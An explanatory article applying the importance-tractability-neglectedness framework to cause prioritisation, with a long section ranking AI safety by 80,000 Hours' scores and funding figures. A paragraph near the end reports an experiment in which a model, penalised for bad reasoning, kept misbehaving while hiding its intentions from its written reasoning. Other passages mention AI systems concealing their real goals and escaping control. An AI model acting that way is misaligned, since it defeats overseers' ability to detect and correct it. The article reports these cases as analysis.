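If a problem receives no money, the first dollar is an infinite percentage increase. Cooper notes that tractability then has infinity in its denominator, so a problem nobody has tried to solve appears unsolvable. Plant raised the opposite difficulty with Halstead's procedure, which begins by ranking problems by scale relative to current spending. Even if helping any one poor person is as cost-effective as helping any other, someone could pick a person who receives no aid, call helping that person a cause, and obtain an infinite ratio of scale to spending. Halstead answered that this is an extreme case, and that economists find price elasticities useful even though they break down in the same way.

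Marginal impact can be finite and well defined even when a problem receives no money. For example, the first $1 million might solve 2% of it. The difficulty comes only from expressing that money as a percentage of current spending, which is zero. Estimating progress per dollar avoids this difficulty. 80,000 Hours instead assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search has shown otherwise, because even obscure problems usually attract somebody. This is sensible when the evaluator has probably missed some existing spending, but it doesn't help with Plant's example. If $1,000 would give the person one more year of healthy life, assuming a budget of $1 million would make the help look about a thousand times too expensive.

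### Where a problem begins and ends

Plant's example also depends on being able to treat one person's poverty as a separate problem. In principle, the choice of problem boundary doesn't change the marginal impact per dollar. Suppose the earlier problem, worth a million life-years, becomes part of a larger one worth 10 million, and nobody works on the added part. Scale rises from 10,000 to 100,000 life-years per percentage point. Doubling the $10 million budget still gains 50,000 life-years, but that is now 0.5% of the problem instead of 5%, so tractability falls from 0.05 to 0.005 points per 1% increase. The product is still 500 life-years per 1% increase, or 0.005 per dollar.

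This holds as long as the extra dollar pays for the same work. If widening the boundary sends the dollar to different work, the answer should change. 80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. That result is fine, but comparing malaria with all of education would be misleading.

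ITN estimates go wrong when people redraw a problem's boundary without estimating tractability again. Lizka Vaintrob described the clearest case, the "cause-stuffing pump", in 2025. An evaluator starts with a plan to vaccinate 100 people, then expands the problem to include another 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone, whom nobody is trying to reach and the plan cannot reach. Scale is now about 1,000 times larger, and neglectedness is unchanged because nobody is spending money on the added people. Tractability should therefore fall by a factor of about 1,000. But an evaluator who relies on Kwa's rule that most problems lie within a 100-fold range of tractability will cut it by a factor of at most 100, so the same vaccinations will look at least ten times better than before.

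In the earlier example, this would turn $200 per life-year into $20. Kwa's rule doesn't justify the change, because it assumes that more money keeps solving more of the problem, and more money for the original plan would never reach the war zone.

Vaintrob thinks the same thing happens unintentionally when people compare a well-defined problem with a vague, broad one. For example, "preparing for the intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI would rapidly speed up its own development) might seem to include ensuring that people divide the resources of outer space ideally. That adds enormous scale, but perhaps nothing that anyone can work on now. Vaintrob recommends counting only the part of a problem that present methods can affect, and comparing problems of similar breadth. A broad definition can still be right if work on the whole field achieves things that work on its separate parts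 would miss.

A related mistake is to count benefits broadly and spending narrowly. Vaintrob's example is "improving institutional decision-making". An evaluator might base its scale on the value of much saner governments and companies, but base its neglectedness only on the people who use that phrase for their work. Suppose these people spend $10 million a year, everyone who improves institutions spends $1 billion in total, and doubling the $1 billion would solve 5% of the problem. Under logarithmic returns, doubling only the $10 million raises the total by 1% and solves about 0.07% of the problem. An evaluator who assumes it would solve 5% overstates marginal impact about seventyfold.

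As with ageing research, counting only deliberate effort is legitimate if tractability refers to a doubling of that same effort. 80,000 Hours also tells evaluators to assess scale and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem for both. But evaluators can easily miss spending under other names or past attempts that failed. Even a consistent count can distort a comparison between two problems if it covers only one country or year and the problems differ in the share of their funding that it captures.

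Problem boundaries can also hide good opportunities, as the title of *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* suggests. Vaintrob imagines someone who thinks that nuclear risk as a whole gets reasonable funding but that nuclear winter does not. That person can define the problem as reducing the harm of a nuclear winter after a major exchange, and use this definition to estimate both scale and spending. Vaintrob trusts quick ITN estimates most for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. Halstead used the same pair to argue that people can meaningfully compare problems by scale and neglectedness.

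### When the factors depend on one another

Even with consistent boundaries, evaluators are unsure of each factor. Multiplying their average estimates gives the right expected value if the factors are independent, but the result can be far off if they aren't.

Moorhouse illustrates this with two puzzles. One pays $1,000 and has about a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour. The other pays $1 and has a 99% chance. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a puzzle and hides it in a box. The average reward is $500.50 and the average chance of success is 49.55%, which multiply to about $248. But an hour's work is worth about $1 on average for the $1,000 puzzle and 99 cents for the $1 puzzle, so an hour's work on the hidden puzzle is worth about $1. The product of the averages is about 250 times too high because the large reward never comes with the high chance of success.

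Multiplying average scale by average tractability can also overstate impact when larger problems are harder to solve. A new virus that spreads fast would do more harm than a slow one and would be harder to contain. Suppose the two are equally likely. People would lose 100,000 life-years to the slow virus, and doubling the effort against it would save 20% of them. They would lose 10 million to the fast one, and a doubling would save 0.1%. A doubling would therefore save 20,000 life-years with the slow virus and 10,000 with the fast one, an average of 15,000. Multiplying the averages gives about 500,000.

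For two factors, the average of the product equals the product of the averages plus their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. Three factors need a covariance term for each pair and a further term for all three. *Responding to Various criticisms of the ITN Framework* (2025) discusses such corrections and concedes that they are unwieldy and probably impractical. Multiplying the factors within each scenario and then averaging the results, as in the virus example, is simpler. The three factors remain usable, but the evaluator has to specify which values occur together.

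*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that neglectedness may depend on the other factors, since other funders' choices can reflect what they know about a cause's importance or tractability. If the budget is known, this dependence doesn't require a covariance term, because a known number doesn't vary. But the evaluator should take the budget into account when estimating scale and tractability. An unfunded field might deserve a lower tractability estimate than a well-funded one that otherwise looks the same, which would offset some of the unfunded field's advantage from being neglected.

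## Ranking AI safety with the three factors

AI safety is work to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, above all by escaping human control. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. It bases this ranking on the problem's enormous scale, the small number of people working on it, and a hopeful guess about its tractability, but people dispute all three.

### Adding up the points

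Two points represent a factor of ten in 80,000 Hours' scoring tables, so an evaluator adds the three scores instead of multiplying the factors. A problem scores 16 for scale if solving it would cut the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points, and 14 if it would cut the risk by one. It scores 12 for neglectedness if at most one person works on it full time, and 6 if 1,000 people do. It scores 8 for tractability if doubling the effort would solve the whole problem, and 6 if doubling would solve 10% of it.

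The following example is illustrative and is not 80,000 Hours' own rating of AI. Suppose that solving the problem would cut extinction risk by 10 percentage points (a score of 16), that 1,000 people work on it (6), and that doubling their number would solve 10% of it (6). The scores total 28. We can also calculate the effect without scores. Another 1,000 people would remove a tenth of the 10-percentage-point risk, which is one percentage point in total, or 0.001 percentage points each. 80,000 Hours' conversion table gives the same figure for a score of 28 and equates it with saving a million years of healthy life annually.

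The total changes if the evaluator counts money instead of people. The tables equate 1,000 workers with $100 million a year, and evaluators are supposed to use whichever count gives the lower score. 80,000 Hours puts current spending on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended) and control (limiting the damage if they don't) at up to $1 billion a year. That spending scores 4 points, so the total drops to 26 and the extra person appears to do a tenth as much good.

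80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems score at least 4 points apart, which is a hundredfold difference. It regards a gap of 3 points or less as a close call. Some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large. A very high score may contain a mistake, and work on a problem that looks unimportant may turn out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw.

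80,000 Hours' estimates for AI have varied widely. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, a gap of more than 6 points. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' current career guide, the figure is about a hundred, or 4 points. A note to the chapter gives a more cautious calculation. If 10,000 people could together lower the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point, they would save 80 million lives in expectation, or 8,000 each. That is perhaps 20 times what one of them could save by donating to global health over a career. The chapter calls this a low estimate, but a factor of 20 is only 2.6 points, which counts as a close call under 80,000 Hours' rule.

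80,000 Hours no longer gives its problems numerical scores. Its website director explained in a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a post on the EA Forum, that the estimates behind the scores had not really been driving the organisation's views and that the scores looked more precise than they were. The ITN framework still shapes the ranking, but the director now draws it up by judgement, starting from the previous list and using surveys of staff and outside advisers.

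### One AI problem becomes several

In its 2022 profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked directly on the problem and that spending on it was about $50 million in 2020. The profile was mainly about AI systems that seek power for goals of their own.

*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains how 80,000 Hours revised its whole list in June 2025. The organisation added a separate entry for AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of one or more countries. It also removed "meta" problems, such as improving institutional decision-making, because they were hard to compare with the problems they were supposed to help solve. The top three are now loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics, and 80,000 Hours calls them nearly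 tied.

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people do research on alignment and control, but only tens of people focus on concentration of power. If the second figure is 30, concentration of power is about 33 times more neglected, which is worth 3 points. The near tie between the two problems then implies that concentration of power is about 33 times worse on scale and tractability combined. 80,000 Hours doesn't claim to have estimated this difference. It says that power grabs might deserve extra people even more than AI takeover does, but also that the problem might look less pressing once more people have studied it.

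### Against pandemics and climate change

80,000 Hours compares public and philanthropic spending on its top problems with spending on climate change, using figures rounded to the nearest power of ten. The neglectedness scores below come from applying its tables to those figures.

| Problem | Rounded annual spending | Score | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $100 billion | 0 | $6–10 billion from philanthropy; $1.6 trillion of all climate finance |
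| Catastrophic pandemics | $10 billion | 2 | under $100 million on the most promising work; $130 billion on all disease outbreaks |
| AI alignment and control | $1 billion | 4 | |

On the rounded figures, AI scores 4 points higher than climate change before scale is considered. The other scores depend heavily on which spending counts as relevant. Most of the $130 billion for outbreaks pays for measures such as vaccines against known diseases, which would be little help against a new engineered virus. Counting all of it would give pandemics about 0 points, while counting only the most promising work would give them at least 6.

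80,000 Hours isn't consistent here either. Its career guide's figures make pandemics ten times more neglected than climate change, but in its ranked list it says pandemic prevention gets only 1/500 as much as climate change. Using the second figure widens the gap between their neglectedness scores from 2 points to 5.4.

The career guide cites Metaculus forecasters, who put the chance of losing a tenth of the world's population by 2100 at about 14% from a pandemic or bioweapon, 11% from nuclear war and 2% from climate change. The ratio between pandemics and climate change is worth 1.6 points for scale. With the 2 points for neglectedness, pandemics lead by 3.6 if the two problems are equally tractable, just below the threshold for confidence. 80,000 Hours would put the lead higher, because an engineered pandemic could kill over 90% of people, whereas even 6°C of warming would leave most of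 the Earth habitable. It also thinks pandemics are unusually tractable. Governments could monitor waste water for new viruses, stockpile protective equipment and fit buildings with ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air.

### What growth does to the score

Stephen McAleese, whose count 80,000 Hours cites, estimated that 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The 2025 figure includes about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese counted staff at organisations that work on AI safety, so the total leaves out people who do such research elsewhere under another name. It probably includes some employees of broader institutes who spend much of their time on other subjects.

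If scale and tractability stay fixed and returns are logarithmic, an extra person in 2025 does 400/1,100, or 36%, as much good as one in 2022, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. The workforce grew by about 40% a year over this period. At that rate, it would take nearly 14 years to grow a hundredfold, which would lower the score by 4 points.

Disagreement about the current headcount affects the neglectedness score more than three years of growth does. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026), 80,000 Hours said that 1,100 might be an undercount and estimated that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks. Its ranked list gives a figure of fewer than 10,000. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is fairly confident that thousands of people work on misalignment alone. An increase from 1,000 people to 10,000 lowers the score by 2 points.

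Funding seems to be growing faster than staff. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a July 2026 survey of grantmakers, reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, is more than doubling its AI safety grants this year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025 and about $177 million in the first half of 2026. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across its causes this year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give $1 billion, but that also covers life sciences and other causes. These figures partly overlap because some funders make grants through others. The survey excludes AI companies' own spending on safety.

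Much larger sums may follow from the November 2026 stock-market listing of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that the company's charitable commitments were worth about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The estimate covers a fund that holds 5% of the company's shares, shares that employees have pledged, and the company's matching contributions. It excludes the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, worth another $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing describes that pledge as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Most employees must wait up to 180 days before they can sell, and the founders up to a year. Once employees move shares into donor-advised funds, no rule requires those funds to pay anything out by a given date.

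None of these totals is a forecast of spending on AI safety. One widely shared projection of at least $37 billion a year, in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), covers giving to every cause. According to TNW, it assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion between them and pay out 10% a year. A model called *AI safety philanthropic capital* estimates that giving to AI safety, strictly defined, will be $6.84 billion a year from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. It projects that the money available for giving will jump in 2028.

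If that much arrived on top of $1 billion a year, the next dollar would do about 13% as much good as it does today, a loss of 1.8 points. A donor deciding now should take some of this into account, because if funding is about to jump, today's budget makes the field look more neglected than it is. But the money may arrive late, go elsewhere, or shrink if Anthropic's share price falls.

### How large the risk is

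The illustration assumed that solving the problem would cut extinction risk by 10 percentage points. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% probability to human extinction or a comparable disaster from AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. 80,000 Hours, which reports both results, thinks the two groups would give higher numbers today because they would expect powerful AI sooner.

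Replacing 10% with 0.38% takes 2.8 points off the scale score, which alone wouldn't overturn a lead of 6 points. Even some prominent sceptics accept a risk that most people would find alarming. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI is easy to control, still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*.

How much extinction matters depends partly on the weight given to people who don't exist yet. If the Earth stays habitable for 100 million years and each century brings a new generation, a million generations could follow this one. Counting them all equally could add as many as 12 points to the scale of any extinction risk, which would outweigh everything else in the tables.

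The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that such figures are much too high, because preventing a catastrophe this century secures the distant future only if the risk stays low afterwards. If every later century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last about four more centuries after this one, rather than a million. 80,000 Hours' website director accepted that reducing the risk probably doesn't have "astronomical" value, but still thinks it is very valuable.

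But the case for prioritizing AI safety doesn't depend entirely on concern for future generations. 80,000 Hours says that AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top even for someone who cared only about people alive now, if they expected transformative AI by around 2030. Without that expectation, the same person would rank global health and factory farming relatively higher, and might put global health first if they also gave no weight to animals. So a reader who disagrees with the ranking may be disagreeing about ethics or about the speed of AI progress.

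### Safety work that companies do anyway

AI companies employ safety researchers too, though perhaps not many. In a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people making sure AI is safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. But it is hard to say who counts as a safety researcher. For example, an engineer who stops a chatbot from inventing facts is improving a product, and may also be learning how to make more powerful systems honest.

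Suppose such work is equivalent to another 3,000 full-time safety researchers. Including it would raise the workforce in the illustration from 1,000 to 4,000 and lower the neglectedness score by 1.2 points. An evaluator can leave it out, as with ageing research, but then has to lower the tractability score to match.

The size of this adjustment depends on whether commercial pressure will lead companies to solve the dangerous part of the problem. A company has a commercial incentive to fix a house-cleaning robot that visibly disobeys its owner. 80,000 Hours doubts that this incentive would work for systems able to hide their real goals, because such a system could look harmless and sell well. If that doubt is right, companies' product work is a poor substitute for dedicated safety research, and the field is more neglected than a count of all the effort suggests.

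### Whether more work would help

Tractability is the weakest of the three estimates. Nobody has measured what share of this problem a doubling of effort would solve, so the illustration's 10% is a round-number guess. The career guide's calculation about 10,000 people offers a check. Adding them to the present 1,000 would be about three and a half doublings. If together they removed one percentage point of a 10-point risk, each doubling would solve about 3% of the problem, which scores 5 points instead of 6. That 3% is also a guess, but it comes from people who favour working on AI, and it is less than a third of the illustration's figure.

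People who expect opposite outcomes can agree that tractability is low. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the only answer is to stop building generally capable AI. If they are right, more alignment research would achieve very little, though campaigning for a halt could achieve a lot. Many people at AI companies expect to solve the problem in the normal course of building the systems, in which case extra research would achieve little because others would succeed without it. The score of 6 is justified only if success is possible but not assured.

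80,000 Hours replies that the stakes could justify the work even if the chance of success is low. Its tables partly support this. If doubling the effort would solve only 0.1% of the problem, the illustration's total falls to 24, but an extra person still saves the equivalent of 10,000 healthy years annually. That result, however, comes entirely from the scale score and the rate used to convert extinction risk into years of healthy life, a rate 80,000 Hours calls extremely uncertain.

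Lizka Vaintrob has pointed out that technical alignment research couldn't remove all the risk from AI, even with unlimited money. Companies racing one another might not use its results, and people could still use perfectly obedient systems to build weapons or seize power. If alignment research could remove at most 4 points of a 10-point risk, an evaluator should either score its scale as 4 points or keep the scale at 10 and lower its tractability score. Politics and regulation might remove some of the remaining 6 points.

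Some safety work may do harm. 80,000 Hours describes an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model for bad behaviour that appeared in its written reasoning. The model continued to misbehave but got better at keeping its intentions out of the text, which made the problem harder to detect. Some people also fear that safety research reassures governments and the public, and so weakens the pressure on companies to slow down. A technique that makes AI do exactly what its owner wants would reduce the risk of losing control of AI but make a power grab easier.

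The scoring tables have no entry for work that increases risk, because negative numbers have no real logarithm and even the lowest tractability score stands for a small amount of progress. In the formula, tractability can be negative. Suppose there is a 60% chance that doubling the effort would remove one percentage point of risk and a 40% chance that it would add one. The expected gain is 0.2 points, a fifth of the figure in the illustration. At even odds the expected gain is zero, and at worse odds an extra person increases the expected risk. Neglectedness is then a reason not to join, because each newcomer adds more risk in a small field than in a large one.
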